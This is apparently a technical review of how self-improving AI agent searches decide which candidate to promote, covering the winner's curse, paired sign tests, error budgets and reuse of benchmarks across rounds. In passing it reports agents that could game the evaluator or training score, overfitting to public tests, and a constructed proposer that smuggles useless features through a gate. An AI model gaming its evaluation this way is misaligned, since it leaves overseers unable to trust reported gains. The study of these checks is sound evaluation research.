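One score can serve both aims if each incorrect program scores the share of tests it passes and each correct program scores 1 plus its speed. The near miss then scores 0.8, the empty program 0 and the incumbent 2. The search can branch from the near miss, but the gate releases only programs that score above 1. Speed cannot make up for a failed test, though a faulty program that passes all the tests still counts as correct.

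### The cost of a false rejection

Losses compound across stages. If each of three stages passes 80% of the truly better candidates, and their errors are independent, 51% of them survive all three. If 3 in 100 proposals are beneficial, the search needs about 65 proposals for each improvement it keeps, compared with 33 if every stage passed all the beneficial ones.

The first cut-off should usually be lenient, because later stages can still catch a weak candidate. In a search with the Darwin Gödel Machine's stages, a weak agent that gets past the 10-task check uses 50 more attempts. Replacing a good agent that the check wrongly rejected would take about 33 new proposals at that success rate, or at least 330 attempts. A looser first cut-off is therefore worthwhile if it saves one good agent for every six weak ones it lets through.

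The Polyglot search had a much stricter early rule. An agent had to solve more than 40% of its first 10 tasks, so at least five, before it could attempt the other 50. Ten tasks are too few for a cut-off this strict, because an agent with a long-run success rate of 40% on such tasks would miss it 63% of the time.

More tests of the same program will not prevent every false rejection, because a program can score poorly when only its numerical constants need adjusting. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied EvoTrace, their dataset of 121 code searches with four systems and five language models. They took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical searches and gave an automatic tuner 24 evaluations per program to adjust the constants. The tuner improved 22 of the programs. Tuned programs did at least as well as the final best program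 of their run in 13 of the 15 cases compared. In one geometry problem, the search finished with a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

A gate normally tests each program with whatever constants the language model wrote, so a better method can fail because its constants are poor. A short round of tuning before the compute-heavy stages would reduce this error and show how much of a reported gain comes from tuning alone.

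### Keeping weaker candidates in an archive

Rejecting a candidate that really is worse than its parent can also lose a useful starting point. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a greedy gate would have discarded both.

To measure how much the archive helped, Zhang and colleagues ran the search with other ways of choosing the parent:

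| Choice of parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison, because always building on the best agent so far amounts to a greedy gate. The version in the last row has no quality gate and builds on its latest agent even when that agent is worse. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its eight-point lead on that benchmark is probably not just luck. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for SWE-bench.

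Keeping every branch open takes a large share of the budget. In EvoTrace, each search ran for 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Pelleriti and colleagues found that most of the budget went on branches that contributed nothing to the winner. Some of this waste is unavoidable, since nobody knows beforehand which branch will succeed.

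In a typical search, about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 searches. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier versions deleted, or filtering out edits that restore deleted code.

They also tested whether a model could find a lost breakthrough again. For 36 programs that had set a new best score, they gave a model the original prompt 10 more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but typically reached 76% of its score. That may be no better than the parent's score, so we can't rely on a search to find a rejected breakthrough again.

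The archive's best scorer also needs a final test on fresh tasks. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, two systems had both improved their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

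The Darwin Gödel Machine still favours parents with high scores of their own. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that such scores are a poor guide to how good an agent's descendants will be. They define an agent's clade as the agent together with all its descendants, and its clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a],

where U is the share of tasks an agent can solve. CMP is the expected quality of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. They prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of the original Gödel machine, if proofs cost nothing, every self-modification costs the same and only the final agent matters.

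Nobody can know CMP during a search, so their system estimates it by dividing the number of tasks the whole clade has passed by the number it has attempted. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its three children pass 10 of 60 each. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its two children pass 30 of 60 and 33 of 60. The estimate is 25% for A (60/240) and 48% for B (87/180), so the system is much more likely to build on B.

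To choose which agent to build on, the system randomly draws a plausible success rate for each agent, based on its clade's passes and failures, and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with few results, so agents in those clades still have a chance of being chosen.

The system also replaces fixed stages with decisions about single tasks. After each attempt, it either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task, favouring agents that have done well so far. A new agent that keeps failing therefore soon stops using the budget. The rule for creating agents keeps their number near N^0.6 after N attempts. With 800 attempts, that is about 55 agents with an average of 15 attempts each. The system makes its final choice using each agent's own results, ignoring those of its descendants.

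To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues measured how well it correlated with the best score that an agent's descendants later reached, leaving out the results most directly tied to that score. When they gave more weight to agents with more results, the correlation was 0.78 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.29 and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench figures were much closer, at 0.51 for the estimate and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. The comparison is not exact, because each method built its own tree of agents.

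Wang and colleagues then ran three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 task attempts each. SICA is an earlier system that always builds on its best agent.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
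| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be due to chance. The saving in computing time is much larger, but some of it comes from running many tests and self-modifications in parallel.

A longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks gives better evidence that the agents improve. After 8,000 attempts, the best agent solved 61.4%, up from 53.2%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, solved 39.6% with the same language model. This run wasn't compared with a rival search method, so it can't show how much the descendant-based measure contributed.

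### Hyperagents: an editable improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns failure logs into an instruction, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies the program, including itself. The modifying part started with little more than an instruction to change any part of the code. Over many rounds, hyperagents added records of past scores, a memory of what had worked, and plans that depended on how many rounds remained.

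Zhang and colleagues ran the search five times on two tasks together, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. On test tasks not used in the search, median accuracy in paper review rose from 0 to 71%, and the robotics score from 0.060 to 0.372. The starting accuracy of 0 is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and random guessing would have scored about 50%. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks reached 59% and 0.348, and neither score differed significantly from the search's result.

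The improvement procedure also worked on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues paired the modifying part from earlier runs with a fresh task-solving part. Accuracy rose by 62 points within 50 rounds, while the original modifying part typically produced no gain. Much of this improvement may again come from learning the answer format. When both hyperagents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the one from earlier runs reached 64% and the one starting from scratch 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

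The cut-offs varied in strictness. In paper review, an agent needed only one correct answer in its first 10 tasks to continue. A reviewer that guessed at random would fail this check about one time in a thousand, so it mainly removed agents that gave no usable answer. On Polyglot, the rule was again more than four of the first 10, and an agent that missed the cut-off got zero for every task it had not attempted. An agent with four correct answers was therefore scored 4 out of 60, or about 7%. It stayed in the archive, but this score made it much less likely to become a parent. The SWE-bench search was far less harsh, because an agent that missed the cut-off kept its measured score.

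Hyperagents could not edit the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. They also hid the final test tasks from the agents, but note that an agent could still game the training score.

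In a further experiment, hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. The evaluator again stayed fixed. The average test score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-written rule. With five runs of each, none of these differences was statistically significant.

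## Telling a real gain from a lucky score

Several of the leads in the previous section amounted to only a few tasks. A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, and a different sample would change it. Language models' answers also vary from run to run, so the score can change even on the same tasks.

If a candidate would solve a share p of all such tasks in the long run, its score on n independent tasks has a standard error, or typical error, of

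√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 40%, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points on 60 tasks and 2.2 points on 500. Halving it takes four times as many tasks.

To pass the Darwin Gödel Machine's cut-off of over 40% on 60 tasks, a candidate must solve at least 25. A candidate with a true success rate of 35% passes by luck about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 45% fails about 26% of the time. The stage would need about 270 tasks to keep both error rates below 5%.

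Published error bars often make scores look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One possible cause is that some tasks resemble each other. A model tends to pass or fail similar tasks together, but the standard error formula treats them as independent.

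### The winner's curse

A gate that picks the highest scorer selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose 16 candidates all have a true rate of 35%, and their errors on 60 tasks are independent. The highest score will average about 46%, and at least one candidate will exceed the 40% cut-off about 95% of the time. On average, the winning score overstates the candidate's true rate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

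Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the error when a gate picks the best of K candidates on fresh tasks:

overstatement = (1 − h) σ κ, where σ² = s² + e² and h = s²/σ².

Here s is the spread of true quality among the candidates, and e is the part of the noise they do not share. κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If s is 3 points and e is 6, the best of four leads the average candidate by 6.9 points on the test, but only 1.4 of those points are real. The curse is worst when candidates are similar in quality, as they usually are late in a search.

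Hu and Tang checked the formula on small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions, and measured true quality on 600 held-out tasks. When the winner was chosen by its score on 16 tasks, its real lead over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. They found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser. When GEPA started from an already strong program and selected candidates on 16 tasks, the reported gain was 25 points on each of two benchmarks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

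A small audit corrects the average error in such reports. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 tasks not used in selection. The audit used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine may show the same effect. Zhang and colleagues chose their best Polyglot agent by its score on 50 tasks, then ran it on the full benchmark:

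| Agent | 50 tasks used for selection | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent | 38.0% | 30.7% |

The starting agent, which was not selected for its score, scored the same on both tests. The best agent scored 7.3 points lower on the larger test, and its gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, so most of the improvement remained. The drop is only about one standard error (6.5 points on 50 tasks), so it suggests a winner's curse but doesn't prove one. Selection could plausibly produce a drop of this size, since the best of just four agents with a true rate of 30.7% would score about 37% on 50 tasks.

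### Comparing results task by task

Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them one task at a time reduces the noise at no extra cost. In the repair example, the incumbent solved 120 of 200 tasks and the candidate 128. Suppose the individual results were these:

| | Incumbent solves | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate solves | 104 | 24 |
| Candidate fails | 16 | 56 |

On 160 tasks the two versions had the same result, so those tasks don't help to separate them. On the other 40, the candidate won 24 and lost 16. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and the candidate would win 24 or more of them 13% of the time. This calculation is a sign test, called the exact McNemar test when the results are right or wrong. A gate that promotes the candidate only when this probability is below 5% would keep the incumbent.

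The same net gain of eight tasks can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many losses lie behind it:

| Wins | Losses | Chance of at least this many wins if equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 4 | 3.8% |
| 24 | 16 | 13% |
| 44 | 36 | 22% |

Pairing helps because both versions tend to find the same tasks hard. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

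and the covariance is positive when the versions succeed and fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the reduction "free" and gives an example in which it removes a third of the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also recommends pairing as a general practice.

The saving is larger for successive versions of one system, which usually agree on most tasks. Suppose a candidate is truly four points better, and the gate should detect this four times out of five while promoting an equally good candidate only 5% of the time. If the two versions ran on separate tasks, each would need about 1,800. With pairing, about 770 tasks are enough if the versions disagree on 20% of them, and about 300 if they disagree on 8%. The repair company's 200 tasks are still too few to detect a gain of this size reliably.

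### PACE and the problem of peeking

A designer who wants to save computation may check the result after every task and stop once the candidate looks better. With an ordinary test, this raises the error rate because each check is another chance for a lucky score to pass. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that allows continuous checking.

The gate starts each comparison with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on every task where the versions differ, bets half of the current stake on the candidate. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The gate promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and keeps the incumbent if the tasks run out first.

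Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. A record of 12 wins and 4 losses passes the ordinary test above but ends at only 8.1 here, so the gate promotes that candidate only if enough of its wins came early.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn gave small Qwen models a harmful instruction, so that deleting it would be a large, known improvement. The greedy keep-if-better rule promoted three or more changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them were not real improvements. PACE promoted the real improvement in all five runs and nothing else. A plain paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well. With a smaller planted gain of 18 points, PACE captured 14 points and keep-if-better captured all 18.

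In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied at random. Keep-if-better still promoted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE promoted fewer than one change per run.

### An error budget for a whole run

The 5% limit in PACE applies to each candidate separately. If 100 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of promotion, about five will be promoted. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the chance of even one false promotion in the entire run.

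The designer sets a total error budget δ, such as 5%. A candidate that looks good on development data goes to a confirmation test on freshly drawn tasks, and the k-th such test may use

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

For δ = 5%, the limits are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. The chance of at least one false promotion cannot exceed the sum of these limits, which stays below 5% however many tests the run includes. Failed tests also use up the budget. The guarantee requires valid evidence for each new candidate, and repeated use of one test set can break that condition. It also assumes that candidates cannot alter the evaluator or the budget records.

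Wu and colleagues tried the gate on an image classifier. In each of two rounds they continued training from the current version at three learning rates and sent the best result to a confirmation test with 25,000 random draws from a pool of images:

| Round | Gain on development data | Wins | Losses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 points | 3,941 | 954 | Promote |
| 2 | 0.4 points | 401 | 405 | Keep incumbent |

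A greedy gate would have promoted both. On separate images, the first candidate raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second was only 0.04 points better than the first. Confirming each candidate took about half a minute of computation, while training for the whole experiment took four hours. A coding agent may need many minutes per task, so confirmation would take up a far larger share of the budget.

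The shrinking limits also make real improvements harder to confirm. For the four-point gain above, with 20% disagreement, the first test would need about 970 tasks and the tenth about 2,100. Wu and colleagues compared the budget with a fixed 5% limit per test in four sets of simulations. The budget cut the share of runs with any false promotion from 3–4% to 0.2% or less, but the final system was worse in all four sets. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of candidates that made no difference, so preventing them helped little.

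*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) later combined this budget with paired tests that allow continuous checking. Sengupta does not prove that the combination is safe when the proposer can exploit the gate's remaining errors, and notes that the gate may keep rejecting changes indefinitely.

### SAGE: counting what an edit breaks

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, treat losses as worse than missed wins, because they regard an accepted edit as irreversible. Their agents follow a written skill document that an optimiser called SkillOpt edits. SkillOpt normally keeps any edit that raises the average validation score. SAGE promotes an edit with w wins and l losses only if it meets three conditions:

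- w − λl > 0, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins must make up for one loss.
- A sign test gives a chance below α. The test asks how often at least w wins would occur if the true share of wins were only λ/(1 + λ), which is a half for λ = 1 and two-thirds for λ = 2.
- The edit breaks no more than a share τ of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

With λ = 2, the repair company's candidate would fail, because 24 wins minus twice 16 losses is −8. It also failed to solve 13% of the tasks that the incumbent could solve.

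Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's own rule on five benchmarks with four language models, using the same number of proposed edits. The regression rate is the share of previously solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. SAGE lowered this rate in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 36.5% to 0% on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, and from 42.8% to 0% on OfficeQA, a test of office documents. SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average.

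The gate rejects edits for causing regressions, so part of the drop in regressions is automatic, and the final scores are more informative. A version with the paired comparison but no significance test gained 6.2 of the 8.7 points, so counting broken tasks seems to have mattered more than requiring statistical significance.

SAGE's lead in all 20 settings is hard to explain by chance, but Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars. They also give no scores for the starting documents, so it is unclear whether SAGE won by finding improvements or mainly by avoiding harmful changes that SkillOpt's rule accepted.

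### Whether these gates produce better systems

Hu and Tang studied that question more rigorously, fixing their plan before the runs and doing eight runs per condition. Small Qwen models rewrote a one-sentence instruction for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model proposed up to four rewrites, and every round used the same selection tasks.

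They compared keep-if-better with three stricter gates. One was the McNemar test at 5%. Another chose the best rewrite on half the tasks and promoted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help, and reduced each measured gain accordingly before deciding. The table gives the gain in held-out accuracy, in points, with 16 selection tasks except in the last column:

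| Setting | Keep-if-better | McNemar | Two halves | Pilot-based | Keep-if-better, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 3.1 |

None of the stricter gates reliably beat keep-if-better. Across the four settings, the pilot-based gate finished 2.1 points behind and the two-halves gate 1.6 points behind, but neither difference was statistically significant. Using 256 tasks helped much more on TREC but did not clearly help on the other two. It also took 16 times as many evaluations.

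The McNemar gate prevented harmful promotions. In 32 runs it promoted three rewrites, all improvements, while keep-if-better promoted 69, of which 19 lowered held-out accuracy. But with 16 tasks, a rewrite needs at least five wins and no losses to pass, so the gate also rejected most of the large early gains on TREC. On TREC, the first rewrite of the crude starting instruction usually helped, and later ones mostly did harm.

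The stricter gates did better when Hu and Tang examined single decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average keep-if-better decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the pilot-based gate raised it by 0.28. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because keep-if-better becomes stricter by itself. When the test set stays the same, an inflated score, like the repair company's lucky 128, is hard for the next candidate to beat.

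Hu and Tang did not test SAGE, so their result does not contradict it. The SAGE experiments suggest that most of its benefit came from putting extra weight on broken tasks, which Hu and Tang's gates did not do. SAGE also used larger models to edit long documents, where a bad edit could break many working parts, while Hu and Tang began with one sentence that had little to break. Wang and colleagues tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data, whereas Hu and Tang fixed the McNemar limit at 5%.

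The SAGE results support using a paired check with a cap on losses when an agent already works well but often regresses. Hu and Tang's results give reason not to expect a significance test to raise the final score, especially with few tasks and large gains still to find. They studied only short instructions and simple scoring, so their finding may not hold for coding agents. It still weakens one argument for strict gates, because the accuracy losses that ZayxShawn saw under keep-if-better also appeared in Hu and Tang's early runs on Banking77 but shrank to almost nothing in the planned study.

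The final score is also the wrong measure if every promoted version goes straight to users, because they experience any drops along the way. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a small language model repeatedly edit an already strong prompt, and drew fresh tasks for each promotion decision. Without a minimum margin, average accuracy fell more than two points below an earlier level in 7 of 10 runs. When a candidate had to win by at least one standard error, no run out of 10 had such a drop. The final gains were almost equal, at 3.7 points without the margin and 3.4 with it, but the margin cut the number of promotions from 120 to 39. Such a margin still protects only what the tasks measure, and Hamm and Zhang note that deleting one of several overlapping safeguards may not change any score.

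## Reusing one benchmark over many rounds

Hamm and Zhang drew fresh tasks for every promotion decision, but few projects can do the same because a good repair task needs a real fault, a working copy of the program and reliable tests. Most projects therefore score every round on the same benchmark.

Reusing a benchmark over many rounds makes it less reliable through adaptive overfitting, where scores rise because earlier results on the test set shaped later candidates. Suppose 9 of the repair company's 200 tasks involve the same date library. The proposer reads the logs of the failed tasks and suggests an instruction about that library. The new candidate solves those nine tasks, the gate promotes it, and later candidates inherit the instruction. The score has risen by 4.5 points, but customers who never use the library gain nothing. After 50 such rounds, the agent's instructions are partly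 tailored to the 200 tasks.

### Why ordinary tests lose their validity

The sign test lets an equally good candidate through at most 5% of the time if nobody used the test tasks to produce the candidate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore advises keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of an analysis. This isn't possible with a gate, because the decision in every round requires the test data.

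Sun and colleagues distinguish adaptive overfitting from the winner's curse within one round and from the errors that build up over many tests. The latter two problems occur even with fresh tasks, and a stricter limit for each test corrects for them. Adaptive overfitting needs a different remedy, as an attack on machine-learning contests shows. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

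Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best list will score about 52.6%. The contestant then takes the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote. The combined list scores about 61% on these labels, but would score 50% on any others. A correction for 1,001 tests raises the pass mark only to about 53%, so the combined list passes easily. It scores well because the contestant used the earlier scores to choose which lists to combine.

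### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to limit what each answer reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that sits between the analyst and the held-out set. For each candidate, it compares the average score on the training data with the average on the held-out data:

- If the two averages are close, it returns only the training score, which the analyst already knew.
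- If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added.

With a threshold of four points, if a candidate scores 82% in training and 81% on the held-out set, the analyst receives a score of 82%. If a candidate scores 90% in training and 79% on the held-out set, the analyst receives a score near 79%. The analyst learns something new about the held-out data only after overfitting to the training data.

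Thresholdout builds on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. The noise ensures that changing any single held-out example hardly affects the answers, so the analyst can't tailor a candidate to particular examples. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

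Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument based on counting. If everything the analyst has learned from the held-out set fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories. Each history fixes the next candidate, so an ordinary test of that candidate is valid. If each test has error probability β, the chance of at least one error across all the histories is at most 2^k × β. Ten yes-or-no answers give 1,024 possible histories, so limiting each test's error probability to about 0.005% keeps the total to about 5%.

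### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contest leaderboards, which need an accurate score only for the best entry so far. The organiser chooses a step size η. An entry that beats the previous best by more than η gets its own score, rounded to a multiple of η. Any other entry gets the previous best score.

With a step of two points and an incumbent at 60%, the Ladder reports 60% for a candidate that scores 61.4% and 64% for one that scores 64.3%. The random-guess attack fails because nearly all the guesses get the same reported score. Each new best score also makes another lucky improvement less likely, so the attacker collects only a handful of useful lists. With k entries and n test examples, the worst error of an ordinary leaderboard grows at least as fast as √(k/n), while the Ladder's grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n.

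A second version doesn't require choosing a step size. An entry must beat the best so far by at least one standard error of the paired difference between them, so the step shrinks as the entries become more alike. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries from a real contest through this version, the top ten barely changed.

The Ladder guarantees the best score to within a margin of error, but it doesn't guarantee that each new best entry truly beat the last, which a promotion gate requires. The proven margin is also wide, exceeding ten points with 10,000 tasks and 200 rounds, although the typical error is probably far smaller. Running searches in parallel widens it further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a contestant with M accounts can force the organiser to use about M times as much test data for the same accuracy, and ten searches that share results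 pose the same problem.

### REUSE: an error budget for every possible history

REUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the counting argument to promotion. The proposer may use any development data, but after each round it is told only which candidate the gate promoted, if any. It receives no test-set scores or results for individual tasks. The test set can therefore influence later candidates only through the list of past decisions, and the possible lists can be counted.

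The gate compares each candidate with the incumbent by the paired sign test. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, the error allowance for one comparison is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)].

α is the error level for the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Each of those promotions could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives K^p, and one more factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The first two terms divide α over rounds and promotion counts so that the total never exceeds α.

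For an error level of 0.05, round 10, two earlier promotions and eight candidates, the parts are:

| Part of the formula | Value |
|---|---|
| t(t + 1) | 110 |
| (p + 1)(p + 2) | 12 |
| Ways to place two promotions in nine rounds | 36 |
| 8³ | 512 |

The allowance is 0.05 divided by the product of these four numbers, or about 2 in a billion. The Statistical Gödel Machine allows about 0.045% for its tenth test, more than 200,000 times as much, but it needs fresh tasks for each test.

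Half of the allowance goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. If the two versions disagree on 10% of 2,000 tasks, the candidate must win at least 143 of those 200. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require 113.

Sun and colleagues also derive the smallest true gain that the gate can reliably detect,

Δ = √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n),

where d is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and n is the number of tasks. In this example ln(2/δ) is 20.7, so Δ is about 4.5 points with 2,000 tasks and 2.0 points with 10,000. The formula is a large-sample approximation. With 2,000 tasks, a candidate exactly at the threshold passes about two times in three.

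This strictness greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. By the same formula, detecting a 4.5-point gain in each of ten rounds would take about 8,700 tasks in total if every round used fresh ones. A company that can generate tasks at almost no cost should still prefer fresh ones, because testing on them requires fewer assumptions.

A much looser rule would be unsafe, because even accept-or-reject answers leak information. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that attaches a useless random feature to each real improvement. A promotion then reveals that the feature happens to look good on this test set. After enough promotions, the proposer combines the useless features into one candidate. This candidate offers no real gain, but it passes if the threshold has not risen fast enough. The proof covers a broad class of threshold rules with graded scores, but not every possible pass-or-fail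 gate.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land from 54 measurements. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes per round to the settings of a standard classifier. Each search ran for 200 rounds, with 30 random seeds for each of two test-set sizes. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on 50,000 separate examples did not rise. The gains below are in percentage points on those separate examples:

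| Gate | False promotions, 2,000 tasks | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 tasks | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight if better | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Same rule, parent from the top four | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Paired test at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Paired test, 5% split over 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
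| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

The share of false promotions fell from as much as 20.7%, in the second row, to 0%. Using only the reused test set, REUSE also certified that the system had improved by an average of at least 5.3 points with 10,000 tasks. The bound held in every run.

Counting histories may not have made the difference. The test that split its 5% over 1,600 comparisons also made no false promotions, even though it ignores adaptive overfitting. REUSE also searched differently. Its proposer worked on a draft that it checked against 20,000 development examples, and the gate tested the draft only when it looked clearly better on those examples. In ten further runs with 2,000 tasks, the gate used the test set only about four times per run.

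Such screening lets the gate detect smaller gains. When the gate tests a single candidate, K is 1, and t counts only the rounds that use the test set. In the fourth test after two promotions, the allowance is about 7 in 100,000, and the smallest detectable gain with 2,000 tasks falls to 3.2 points. A variant of REUSE that tested a candidate in every round also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 tasks it promoted only one candidate per run.

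On this task, the simplest gate reached the same final accuracy as REUSE, whose main benefit was making each step trustworthy. After up to 1,600 proposals, the reused test set overstated the simplest gate's final gain by only about 0.4 points, so most of that gate's false promotions did little lasting harm.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Covertype resembles frontier research only loosely. It has many nearly independent examples, and each candidate is a list of eleven settings. A 7-billion-parameter proposer that chooses settings can do little to exploit a test set. A frontier agent may rewrite whole programs, and its benchmark may have a few hundred related tasks. If the worked example used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest detectable gain would be about nine points, which is more than most single changes achieve. The experiment shows that the procedure works when its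 assumptions hold, but how often they hold for coding agents remains untested.

REUSE assumes that the test set is independent of everything that shaped the search before it began, including the proposer's training. This assumption fails if the proposer is a language model that was trained on the benchmark's tasks or answers. Its first candidate may already fit them, and counting later decisions does not account for that. A promotion can also be false when the candidate is a newly trained model whose training data contained the answers, because it wins by recalling them. The sign test then correctly finds a gain on tasks like these, but the tasks no longer represent new work.

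Private tasks written after the training cutoff of every model involved give the best protection, but only while information about them stays out of the design process. An engineer who looks at the test scores, adjusts the proposer and starts again with the same tasks leaks information that the formula doesn't count. Task logs and error messages can also leak information.

### The evidence that reuse does little harm

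The main objection to these methods is that researchers have reused benchmarks for years with less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original image sources and following the original selection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

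The new images were probably harder, although the drop in scores looks like severe overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old tests, so overfitting should have made their gains shrink on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models' ranking hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the images that human annotators had matched to their labels most consistently, the ImageNet drop of 12 points became a gain of 2.

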